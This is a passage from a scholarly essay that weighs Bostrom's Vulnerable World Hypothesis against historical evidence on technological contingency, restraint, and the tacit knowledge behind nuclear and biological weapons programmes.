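Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) deals with the guidance of nuclear missiles, a technology much closer to Bostrom's fears. An inertial guidance system uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure the missile's own movements, and calculates its position without any outside signal. MacKenzie traced the growing accuracy of these systems to bargaining and conflict among laboratories, contractors, armed services and politicians, rather than simply to engineers improving things. The US Navy at first accepted modest accuracy for its Polaris missiles, which were good enough to threaten cities, while parts of the Air Force wanted to be able to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. Airlines used related instruments, but cared more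 about reliability and cost once the instruments were accurate enough for navigation.

MacKenzie and Wajcman add that American and Soviet designers both started from the German V-2 but developed significantly different missiles. They also conclude from MacKenzie's research that even the accuracy of an existing missile can be complex and disputed, and that politics often influenced the weapons indirectly, through technologists' efforts to keep politicians from looking inside them.

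The missile study is more awkward for Bostrom than the bicycle study. A missile accurate enough to hit a silo, rather than just a city, has a new capability, and one that bears directly on his Type-2a vulnerability, the "safe first strike". If the improvement in accuracy depended on particular military services and laboratories pressing for it, then the capability, and not merely the form of the weapon, was to some extent a social choice. Bostrom could reply that two hostile superpowers would predictably make that choice. MacKenzie and Wajcman give him some support because, like Dafoe, they hold that military and economic competition forces technological change.

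### Simultaneous discovery

The main evidence on the other side is that people often make the same discovery independently. In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn and his collaborator Dorothy Thomas argued that an invention must, in a sense, occur once its components exist. MacKenzie and Wajcman quote their question: "Given the boat and the steam engine, is not the steamboat inevitable?" Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made, including calculus and the telephone.

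The sociologist Robert Merton took the argument further in 1961, after he and Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. He argued that many discoveries credited to one person are also multiples, since scientists often abandon a line of work when a rival publishes first. Bostrom relies on the same idea in "easy nukes", where physicists abroad would find the secret even if no American leaked it. He also cites the historian David Holloway's judgement that the Soviet Union would have taken at most a year or two longer to build its bomb without its spies in the Manhattan Project.

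MacKenzie and Wajcman report the historian Edward Constant's objection that apparent inventions of the same thing often turn out to be inventions of importantly different things. This matters a good deal for explaining why a device took the form it did, but less for Bostrom's argument, because bombs of different designs can still destroy a city.

A more serious difficulty is that rival inventors usually aren't independent. They read the same journals and work on the problems their era rewards, so when they arrive at the same invention, it shows only what people in similar circumstances tend to find. The Soviet physicists also knew after Hiroshima that a bomb was possible, which was valuable information in itself.

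Merton's figures are also compatible with many missed discoveries. Suppose that all discoveries are equally easy and that searchers find them independently, with an average of *m* discoverers for each. The number of discoverers per discovery then follows a Poisson distribution, so there should be *m*/3 times as many triple discoveries as double ones, and *m*/4 times as many quadruple ones as triple ones. Merton's counts give values for *m* of about 0.85 and 1.33 respectively. The share of discoveries that nobody makes in the period would be e<sup>−*m*</sup>, or between 26 and 43 per cent. This calculation is rough because real discoveries differ in difficulty, but it shows that multiples can be common even when a large minority of possible discoveries go unmade.

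Later searchers can still make the discoveries that were missed. If *m* is 1, about 37 per cent have still not been made after one period, but only about 5 per cent after three equally busy periods. Simultaneous discovery is therefore better evidence that people will make a discovery eventually than that they will make it by a particular date. Bostrom's hypothesis sets no date, so the weaker conclusion is enough for him, as long as people keep searching.

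### One capability, several designs

The bicycle shows how social choice and convergence can coexist. On early bicycles the pedals turned the front wheel directly, so each turn of the pedals moved the rider forward one wheel circumference. Scientific American (1973) gives this distance as perhaps 10 feet, compared with 16 feet or more on a modern bicycle. At 60 turns a minute, 10 feet per turn is about 7 miles an hour and 16 feet is about 11. In this example, the capability is moving about 16 feet with each turn.

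One way to make a bicycle go farther with each turn of the pedals was to enlarge the wheel. Some high-wheelers had front wheels 60 inches across, with a circumference of about 15.7 feet. Another way was to use a chain. A 28-inch wheel covers only about 7.3 feet per revolution, but if a chain connects a 44-tooth sprocket at the pedals to a 20-tooth sprocket at the wheel, the wheel goes round 2.2 times for each turn of the pedals and the bicycle moves about 16.1 feet.

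The choice between them mattered to people who wanted to ride. A high wheel suited athletic young men, and a fall from it was dangerous. Pinch and Bijker note that women were not supposed to ride one. A historian who asks why bicycles became low, safe and respectable has to write about clothing, racing and manners. But someone asking only whether people would ever travel 16 feet per turn of the pedals could have ignored most of that, because either design could achieve it.

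Nuclear weapons have the same structure. The Manhattan Project built one kind of bomb from uranium and another from plutonium, and the United States used both within three days in August 1945. If either design had failed, the other would still have given the United States an atomic bomb.

However, the line between capability and design depends on how much the description includes. "A nuclear explosion" is a broad capability, with at least two ways to achieve it. "A nuclear explosion that one person can produce from household materials" is far narrower and seems physically impossible. Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability includes ease of use, which is partly a matter of design. Social-shaping scholars therefore have more to say about it than the word "capability" suggests. The completion conjecture covers only basic capabilities, so it also offers less support for a Type-1 vulnerability than one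 might expect.

### What would show that a capability was contingent

To show that society might never have acquired a capability, a critic needs to show more than that society chose among designs for it. The best evidence would be a long period in which people had the components, the knowledge and a good reason to combine them, and still did not. Such cases are hard to establish. For example, people in ancient Mexico made small figures on wheels, but nobody in the Americas built carts before Europeans arrived. Mexico had no oxen or horses to pull a cart, so a component was missing, and the lack of carts is weak evidence of social choice.

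Organizations that shared a technology and then diverged provide another kind of evidence. MacKenzie and Wajcman describe how the German chemical company I. G. Farben used high-pressure hydrogen to make ammonia, then wood alcohol and finally petrol from coal. The American company Du Pont took the first two steps but not the third. I. G. Farben went further largely because the German state wanted to be independent of foreign raw materials in wartime.

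This shows that making petrol was not a natural next step, but it doesn't show that the world might have done without synthetic petrol. In 1935, ICI opened a plant in Britain to make petrol from coal, and South Africa began production by a different process in the 1950s. In both cases, the government was worried about its supply of imported oil. The capability did depend on a social condition, but that condition kept recurring among rival states. To count strongly against Bostrom, a capability would have to depend on circumstances that were unlikely to arise again, or that people could deliberately prevent.

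Path dependence may provide some cases. Engineers improve the technologies that people adopt and neglect the others, so an early accident can leave a rejected technology inferior for a long time. If a dangerous capability needs decades of expensive improvement, a society that never starts may never get close to it. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that a clearly better technology would be locked out permanently, because governments and companies can subsidize it until it catches up. MacKenzie and Wajcman note that military buyers did this for solid-state electronics, which was at first worse than valves by most commercial criteria. This precedent is discouraging for weapons, because armed forces are the buyers most likely to pay for a destructive technology before it works well.

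The evidence that invention is contingent is strongest for capabilities that take a long, expensive and deliberate programme, as missile accuracy did. It is weakest where many small groups already have the components and any one of them could succeed, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario.

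## Ask whether a dangerous technology can be refused or delayed

When a technology takes a long, deliberate programme to develop, people have time to refuse it. They may not use that time, because somebody has to notice the danger, persuade everyone else to stop, and keep them persuaded. Bostrom calls giving up a technology on purpose "technological relinquishment", and his view of it depends on how much people would have to give up.

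### What Bostrom rejects and what he accepts

Bostrom writes that relinquishment in its general form "looks exceedingly unpromising". He defines technology so broadly that ending its development would mean ending nearly all inventive activity worldwide. He doubts that anyone could do this, and he thinks that success would itself be an existential catastrophe because humanity would stagnate permanently.

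He is more hopeful about giving up particular lines of research, and recommends differential technological development, which slows dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. His protective examples are outbreak monitoring, air filtration and better ways to detect secret weapons programmes. Delay could help even without a new defence, if civilization is gradually getting better at handling dangerous inventions. But he doesn't think the policy is enough by itself, because it fails where a defence is much harder to develop than the weapon, or where attackers would keep the advantage even after both technologies had matured.

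Protective work also needs funding. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) points out that safety is often close to a public good, which markets undersupply. He suggests taxing technologies that harm third parties, but considers the general problem of making protective work profitable unsolved.

Bostrom points out that even one scientist shifts the date of a discovery. Suppose that 100 laboratories are looking for a dangerous discovery, that each has the same constant chance of success, and that together they would take ten years on average. If one laboratory stops, the average wait rises to about 10.1 years, a delay of roughly five weeks. If 50 stop, the average wait doubles to 20 years. This assumes that the remaining laboratories don't hire the people who left or speed up in response.

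### Ćirković's mechanic and his map

Ćirković thinks that Bostrom gives up on relinquishment too quickly, and compares the problem to repairing his own broken-down car. Repairing a car "in its general form" also looks exceedingly unpromising, since it has tens of thousands of parts and he doesn't know which have failed. But he goes to a mechanic, rather than concluding that he must buy a new car or that the manufacturer must monitor every part continuously (presumably a joke about the High-tech Panopticon). A good mechanic doesn't know every part in detail, but has a mental map of what the groups of parts do and which are likely to fail.

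Ćirković wants a similar map for technology. It would resemble the "tech tree" of strategy games, in which a player needs certain inventions before others become available. Researchers would work out which technologies known physics allows, mark the dangerous branches, and consider how to suppress the worst of them. Critics say the space of technologies is too complex to map. Ćirković replies that people have often called things impossible that soon became ordinary, as when Orville Wright said that no aeroplane would ever fly from New York to Paris. He admits that such mistakes don't prove a map is feasible, but he puts the burden of proof on the sceptic.

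The analogy weakens Bostrom's argument less than Ćirković suggests, because Bostrom already accepts repairs to individual parts but rejects taking every car off the road. A mechanic has also seen many broken cars of the same model, whereas nobody has examined a civilization that drew a black ball. And the mechanic needs permission from only one owner, while a map might show every government where a dangerous technology lies without giving any of them a way to keep the others from developing it. Ćirković partly concedes this when he says that a map can show where it is relatively safe to go but can't guarantee that anyone will arrive there.

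He does not discuss the danger that the map itself would help people looking for a black ball. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase risk by creating information hazards, which are true information that enables somebody to do harm. Nielsen compares this to folk stories in which saying a demon's true name summons it. His example is Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, who told the writer John McPhee that there was a very simple way to make a crude bomb but refused to describe it. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and then worked out a design. This did little harm because plutonium was still hard to get, but a similar hint about a weapon made from common materials could be disastrous.

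Suppose researchers have a 10 per cent chance of stumbling on a certain black ball in the next 20 years, and a map would reduce this to 2 per cent by warning them away. The map would be worth having only if secrecy kept the chance of it leading someone to develop the technology deliberately below about 8 per cent. A coarse map would be safer than a detailed one, because it could name a class of organisms or materials without describing a method. It would also be harder to act on, since governments would have to restrict the whole class.

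### Fission results, 1939 to 1940

Szilard foresaw the danger of a nuclear chain reaction but was wrong about where to look for one. He secretly patented the idea in 1934, years before anyone knew of a process that could sustain such a reaction. In Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, explains that Szilard was not thinking of fission and wanted to start testing elements with iridium, which is 15 places away from uranium in the periodic table. Wellerstein says that Szilard's contemporaries, perhaps accurately, took him for something of a crank.

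The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938, and the news became public the following month. Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts only two people who had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the previous six years. After the news, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of it independently within about a week. The discovery of fission had made the idea obvious, and the best time for secrecy had passed before most physicists knew there was anything to hide.

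Szilard asked other physicists not to publish on chain reactions. He persuaded colleagues in the United States, Britain and Denmark, but Joliot-Curie refused, and his team published in *Nature* in March and April 1939. The April paper gave the number of neutrons that fission releases, which was high enough for a chain reaction. A week later, Ord reports, a secret meeting on fission took place in Germany, and the war office began a project immediately afterwards. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes a study of the episode by Grace, concludes that the paper caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Bostrom and two colleagues call this sort of problem the "unilateralist's curse". When many people decide separately whether to publish, one who judges the risk differently can decide for everyone.

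Withholding research worked better in 1940, when American journals began to hold back sensitive papers and Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested graphite that contained impurities, judged it unsuitable, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. MIRI concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, although this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for other reasons. Withholding papers could also reveal that there was something to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed the reason, and wrote to Stalin.

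Many physicists could therefore have thought of a bomb in 1939, but only a state willing to pay for an enormous programme could build one. According to Ord, the American programme employed a thousandth of the country's population at its peak. A state that succeeded stood to gain a great deal. The restraint wasn't global, and it lasted only weeks for the decisive measurement, although the habits it started developed into the secrecy of the Manhattan Project.

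Szilard's attempt to keep results from Germany provides little evidence about whether physicists could have agreed to leave the bomb unbuilt everywhere. He wanted his own side to have the bomb first, and he later helped to build the first reactor. He was trying to delay a rival, and a delay would have been enough if it lasted until the war ended.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. One worry was that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might spread among people. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume under containment matched to the estimated risk, but that nobody should yet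 do the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the risks came to seem smaller than feared.

MIRI's *New report* (2015) on the conference, which introduces another of Grace's case studies, notes that people sometimes cite Asilomar as a successful example of scientists acting before a danger had materialized. It did get competitors to stop, even though the technology was already in use and the scientific rewards were large. Commercial rewards followed quickly. Herbert Boyer, who signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and in 1978 it announced that bacteria had produced human insulin. But the letter asked Boyer and his competitors only to wait for these rewards, which is much easier than giving them up.

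Although the letter had no legal force, scientists in open research seem to have observed it widely. But in the same years the Soviet Union, whose scientists attended the conference, was setting up Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons organization that later used genetic engineering on pathogens. The moratorium restrained the people who cared about its purpose, but it did not stop a programme that Bostrom would have worried about far more.

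The full pause lasted about seven months, as its organizers intended. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* uses "Asilomar" for a general process in which scientists call for a moratorium until they can meet to sort out the issues. Such a moratorium ends when the participants find acceptable conditions for going on. In 1975 those conditions were mostly physical and biological barriers. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* observes that much of the thinking from Asilomar equated containment with safety, which gives little guidance about organisms intended for release. It also gives little guidance about an organism so dangerous that no laboratory should make it.

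### Mirror life, since 2024

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that mirror each other, and living things use only one form of each. Nearly all the amino acids in proteins are left-handed, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism might evade much of the immune defence of humans, animals and plants, because immune systems recognize microbes partly by the shape of their molecules. Organisms that prey on bacteria might not recognize it either. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not real. Adamala had worked towards making a mirror cell and had stopped.

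The warning resembles an entry on Ćirković's map. The scientists identified a dangerous branch of technology before anyone could reach it, and they described a class of organisms without explaining how to make one. They judged that early publicity would do more good than harm, partly because they thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments. If they were right, a malicious reader could do little with the idea in 2024, but funders and scientists could act on it immediately.

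Scientists and policymakers have since met to discuss the risks, at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium the same year. None of these steps legally binds laboratories. There is also disagreement about where research should stop. Mirror-image proteins could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and a mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins, might produce them cheaply. But a mirror ribosome would also be an important component of a mirror cell. In Bostrom's amended urn, an elastic band connects the two technologies, so pulling out the white ball (the ribosome) would bring a possible black ball (the cell) closer.

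In October 2026 the warning was less than two years old, and it had not forecast that anyone would be able to build mirror bacteria by then. Their absence therefore doesn't show whether the restraint works. Evidence that it works will come only when a well-funded laboratory could build them and decides not to.

| | Fission results | Recombinant DNA | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it within reach? | The idea was; a bomb needed a vast state programme | Yes, for many laboratories | No, probably not for at least a decade |
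| Did anyone gain much from building it? | Yes, in military power | Yes, in science, medicine and profit | Little from the whole organism, more from steps on the way |
| Was the restraint global? | No, the Paris team refused | Widely observed in open research, but not by Soviet weapons scientists | Widely supported, but voluntary |
| Did it last? | Weeks for the decisive result, longer for later ones | About seven months, then rules that became looser | Too early to tell |

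The campaign against mirror life has the best chance of lasting, but the reasons for this limit what other campaigns can learn from it. Almost nobody would profit from a complete mirror bacterium, and no country has an obvious military use for a weapon that would also infect its own people and crops. A technology that was close to being developed, profitable and useful in war would be much harder to refuse. The people in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" would not be deterred by harm to their own side, but they would need a capable laboratory, and with luck they would never have one.

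### The wider record of restraint

Three cases are too few to settle how often refusal works. Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, surveys many more in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He wanted to know whether societies could restrain advanced AI, but most of his evidence comes from older technologies. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. Edward Teller's proposed bomb of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima, never got past the design stage. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. Maas has said his full list contains about 160 candidates, many of which need more investigation.

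Some of Maas's examples also bear on whether invention is contingent. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, although Maas presents it as an easy improvement to make. Investors in England neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Both examples come fairly close to what a critic of Bostrom needs. But people eventually adopted both inventions, and nobody was keeping the flying shuttle out of use because it was dangerous.

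Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also argues that people have no economic incentive to build machines that would mostly harm their makers. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will set out to build a black ball for profit, but it helps less when the danger is a by-product of something useful, as it might be with cheap DNA synthesis.

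AI Impacts, a research group, has looked for cases in which the incentives were strong. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that the group has investigated:

- Geoengineering, which might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has inhibited the experiments that would have to come first.
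- Nuclear power in some countries, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Local opposition grew into national movements, and accidents strengthened it.
- Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, which AI Impacts thinks could have saved 100,000 to a million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic.

These are order-of-magnitude estimates and open to reasonable dispute. Even so, they count against the view that people always adopt a technology when the incentive is large enough. They don't show that refusal can be complete. Countries such as France and China went on building reactors, British researchers did infect volunteers with the coronavirus in 2021, and in 2022 a small American company released balloons from Mexico carrying sulphur dioxide, which reflects sunlight. A country that refuses nuclear power isn't endangered if its neighbour accepts it, but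 a single country that accepts a black ball could be enough to cause catastrophe.

Human reproductive cloning may be the strongest candidate for a technology that has been refused everywhere. Grace lists it among technologies that countries barely pursue, even without explicit coordination. Scientists in Shanghai announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, so cloning a human may well be feasible, but no one has credibly reported doing it. The incentive is modest, though. Few people want a clone enough to pay for one and accept the medical risks, and a state would wait decades for any benefit.

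### Missing cases and false ones

Two biases affect these lists, in opposite directions. The first may make restraint look rarer than it is, because successful suppression leaves little trace. If a physicist had realized in 1950 that something terrible was possible, told nobody and changed fields, no historian would know. Bostrom considers most attempts at scientific self-censorship to have been half-hearted and ineffectual, but he concedes that truly successful ones might not show up in the public record. Maas adds that weapons that were built are better remembered than those that were not.

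Other cases may not be restraint, because the abandoned project would never have worked or was not worth the money. Maas suggests that early electric cars lost ground partly because Americans thought petrol cars more masculine, but limited batteries and cheap petrol could explain much of the decline. Teller's enormous bomb may have gone unbuilt because armed forces had no use for it. Maas warns in another version of the essay, *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint, and lessons for AI*, that many of his case studies need further analysis. But he thinks people also make the reverse mistake of assuming that a state found a weapon unworkable when it dropped the weapon out of concern about risk.

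Suppose historians list 100 dangerous technologies, of which people built 60 and dropped 40, an apparent refusal rate of 40 per cent. If 30 of the dropped projects were never feasible, the true rate is 10 out of 70, or about 14 per cent. If all 40 were feasible and historians have missed another 40 that people dropped quietly, the true rate is 80 out of 140, or about 57 per cent. The same list is compatible with either rate, and both are well below 90 per cent, which was still too low in the earlier example of ten dangerous capabilities. Past rates may be too pessimistic, because people would presumably try harder to refuse a technology if they knew it was a black ball, but they would have to try much harder to succeed often enough.

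Wartime work on uranium enrichment shows why abandonment is hard to interpret. American, British and Soviet teams tried to separate uranium isotopes with centrifuges, ran into practical trouble, and turned to other methods. In 1945 this would have looked like a technology that didn't work. After the war, small teams made centrifuges work with fairly minor changes, and according to Ord they were about 50 times as efficient as the alternatives. The wartime teams had abandoned a feasible technology because they settled on a basic design too early. A critic can cite this as evidence that feasible technologies go undeveloped, but Bostrom could reply that the technology came back within a few years and made enrichment easier.

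### Delay and permanent refusal

Most of the evidence supports the claim that a dangerous technology can be delayed. Grace rightly complains that people treat a temporary delay as if it were no delay at all. The fission, recombinant DNA and strep A cases refute determinism if it means that nobody can influence the timing of invention, but Bostrom doesn't hold that view, since he recommends delay himself.

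To contradict the hypothesis, a critic must show that a refusal would last as long as the technology would be dangerous and the world remains in the semi-anarchic default condition. If a reliable defence against mirror bacteria arrived in 2070, refusing to create them until then would be enough. Bostrom's difficult cases are technologies for which no adequate defence ever arrives, so refusal would have to be permanent unless the political order changed. A critic of his policy advice has less to show. If delays could usually last until defences were ready, extreme surveillance would be harder to justify, even if they might not stop one or two black balls.

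Whether a refusal can be permanent depends on how the pressure against it changes over time. If a ban has a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, it has about an even chance of surviving 34 years and a 13 per cent chance of surviving a century, and it will almost certainly fail eventually. If the annual risk instead starts at 2 per cent but halves every 20 years, the chance that the ban never fails is about 56 per cent. With three such technologies, if the bans fail independently, the chance that none ever fails is about 18 per cent.

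The risk might fall if a taboo strengthens, if specialists leave the field and their skills disappear, or if something safer meets the same need. It might rise if general scientific progress makes the forbidden step easier and more obvious, as the discovery of fission did for the chain reaction. Bostrom expects the risk to rise in "easy nukes", where any inventive student could eventually have an insight that once took genius. The risk from a 10-gigaton bomb seems more likely to fall, since the bomb remains enormously difficult to build and nobody seems to want one. The risk from mirror bacteria could rise or fall, and much may depend on whether laboratories develop mirror ribosomes for medicine in the meantime.

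## Ask whether a technology is easy to misuse in itself

When specialists leave a field, the skills behind a dangerous technology may disappear with them. Skill also affects whether a technology is "so easy to use", which is part of Bostrom's definition of a Type-1 vulnerability. On the social-shaping view, ease of use depends on the people trying to use a device as well as on the device itself. A car, for example, is easy to drive for someone who has had lessons and lives near a petrol station.

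Most weapons need far more support than a car. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists what a state needs for a nuclear weapon besides the will to have one: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, money, a test site, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. He calls the list incomplete. The "easy nukes" thought experiment removes nearly all of these requirements by stipulation. The objection is that no real technology would be like that, because someone has to supply the skill and organization.

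### Un-inventing the bomb

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this objection to nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argued that people could lose the ability to make the bomb even if every document survived, because the work also depends on tacit knowledge, which passes from person to person. If design stopped and the last designers died without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of the craft by trial and error. Humanity would then have un-invented nuclear weapons in what they call an "important (though qualified) sense". They suggest that a break of about two generations might be long enough for this to happen.

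*Knowing Machines*, a collection of MacKenzie's essays, sets out their evidence at length, beginning with Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. By early 1943 physicists understood the principle of the bomb well, and some expected the design to be easy once they had the material. The first plan for the laboratory was for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but much of it came from practical engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

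MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said that the programs left out some of the physics and that they needed experience to know when to trust them. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't. New designers needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to complete their training. The United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

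Many of the people who gave this testimony opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and the need for hands-on experience was an argument for continuing to test. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this possible bias, but reply that the minority who favoured a ban also accepted the role of tacit knowledge, as did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

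Later weapons programmes provide evidence that doesn't depend on what designers say about themselves. If written knowledge were enough to build a weapon, a country that had it should have needed much less time than the Americans did.

| Country | What it could draw on | Years to first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No earlier programme | 3 (1942–1945) |
| Soviet Union | A detailed description of the American bomb, from the spy Klaus Fuchs | 4 (1945–1949) |
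| Britain | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos | 5 (1947–1952) |
| France | Scientists with wartime experience of materials, but not of bomb design | 5 (1955–1960) |
| China | Soviet training and equipment, but little help with the design | 9 (about 1955–1964) |

Britain set out to copy the American bomb and ended up with a different design. Pakistan may be an even clearer case. According to American officials, China gave Pakistan a design that had already worked in a test, and Pakistan still took several years to master an important part of the technology.

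These dates don't measure how hard the design was, because each country also had to produce the nuclear material, and some had less money or were in less of a hurry than the Americans. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could tell, every country's first test succeeded, which counts against any strong claim that the skill is local to one laboratory. The second American weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, had access to the documents from Los Alamos, but its first tests failed, partly because it deliberately tried something new.

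Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes Livermore's "Nth Country Experiment" of the 1960s, in which three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons produced a credible design from unclassified sources. They never had to build anything, and when they proposed a test, the laboratory's experts told them what the result would have been. The experiment shows that a few capable people could work out the explicit part of the knowledge, but it barely tested the tacit part that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind.

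MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons not to exaggerate their conclusion. Everyone would still know that a bomb was possible, which would encourage people to persist after early failures. Some of the skill would survive in other fields, such as civilian nuclear power. Since every well-documented programme was ambitious, nobody knows whether a group that wanted only a crude device could take a much shorter route.

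The last reservation matters most for a Type-1 vulnerability, because the apocalyptic residual would presumably settle for a crude weapon. Mackenzie and Spinardi say in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of the research, that South Africa did take short cuts to some extent, but that American intelligence still knew about the programme and could follow it in reasonable detail. If a weapon takes hundreds of staff and several years to build, ordinary intelligence work has a fair chance of finding it without a High-tech Panopticon.

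Bostrom's remark that "we cannot un-invent" is therefore too simple for nuclear weapons, but his hypothesis still holds. It needs dangerous knowledge to last only until somebody misuses it, and two generations leaves a lot of time for that. The skill also would not lapse just because governments stopped paying attention to it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes lasting disarmament as "unmaking" a whole system of materials, skills, meanings and institutions. Somebody would have to organize that, and rival states would have to agree to it.

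### Why biological weapons programmes underperformed

Scarce material has been the main obstacle to nuclear weapons. Biological weapons have no such obstacle, since much of the equipment has peaceful uses and can be bought. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, describes a "standard narrative" in which science has simplified the necessary skills and the organisms are all around us. In 2008 an American commission used similar reasoning to predict an attack, most likely biological, by 2013, but no biological attack with mass casualties followed.

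Adalja credits the scholar Kathleen Vogel with identifying the importance of tacit knowledge in this field. Vogel argued that American threat assessments focused on materials and published techniques, and gave too little weight to how scientists work and the setting in which an experiment succeeds. An intelligence analyst can see a published method as a recipe even when other laboratories struggle to repeat it.

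Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, tested the standard narrative by interviewing, with a colleague, scientists, technicians and managers from the former American and Soviet bioweapons programmes. In Hear This Idea's interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says that expertise in civilian biology did not transfer easily to weapons. One Soviet institute founded in the 1970s recruited leading specialists, who then spent about five years learning techniques that had no civilian use, even with teachers from an older weapons facility. The American programme started without such teachers, and its veterans told her that they had needed about two decades.

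The skill was also largely specific to each organism, so a group that failed with one and switched to another that looked easier had to start again. In her view, only the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded in developing biological weapons, and even their success was limited.

Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that a programme can have the right information and experts and still fail to produce a weapon. The outcome also depends on how the work is organized, who manages it, and whether people in different parts of the programme can learn from one another. Secrecy makes such learning harder, because a covert programme has to restrict the conversations through which tacit knowledge spreads. Chapter titles in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to bioweapons* (2014) describe the American programme as "scientific progress, operational failure" and the Soviet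 one as "failed integration".

The best-known terrorist example is Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese religious group whose members included trained scientists. The police were slow to investigate it because of its religious status. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, without any known casualties. It did more harm with chemical weapons, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands when its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

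Ouagrham-Gormley argues that Aum had money and members with scientific degrees, but that organization and secrecy held it back, as they had held back much larger state programmes. The group gave the work to a small circle of trusted members, who couldn't consult outside specialists about what was going wrong.

Bostrom draws a different point from Aum. It and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them, so he argues that the apocalyptic residual, or something close to it, can include well-funded organizations. The two readings are compatible, because Aum was willing but not able, and the hypothesis is about what happens when groups like it become able. Aum's failure is also weaker evidence than it may seem, since a better-managed group might have avoided some of its mistakes.

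Experts, too, can misjudge the difficulty. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that she had asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could produce a biological weapon, and he first said it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the whole process, he thought of something else they would have to know at each stage, and eventually admitted that it wasn't so simple. Former American weapons scientists reacted the same way. People often don't notice their own tacit skills, which is a reason to distrust an expert's first impression that something is easy.

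### When a skill becomes a product

The main reply is that people stop needing a skill once it is built into technology. A ship's officer once trained for years to find a position at sea, but today anyone can read it from a phone, because engineers have put the skill into satellites and software. If the same happened to every skill that a weapon requires, the history of older weapons programmes would be a poor guide to the future.

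MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nobody can simply extrapolate from the 1940s, because the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge moves as machines take over some of the skill. They call this "black boxing". For example, computers now do calculations that Los Alamos gave to rooms full of people, and firms sell equipment that early weapons programmes had to design for themselves.

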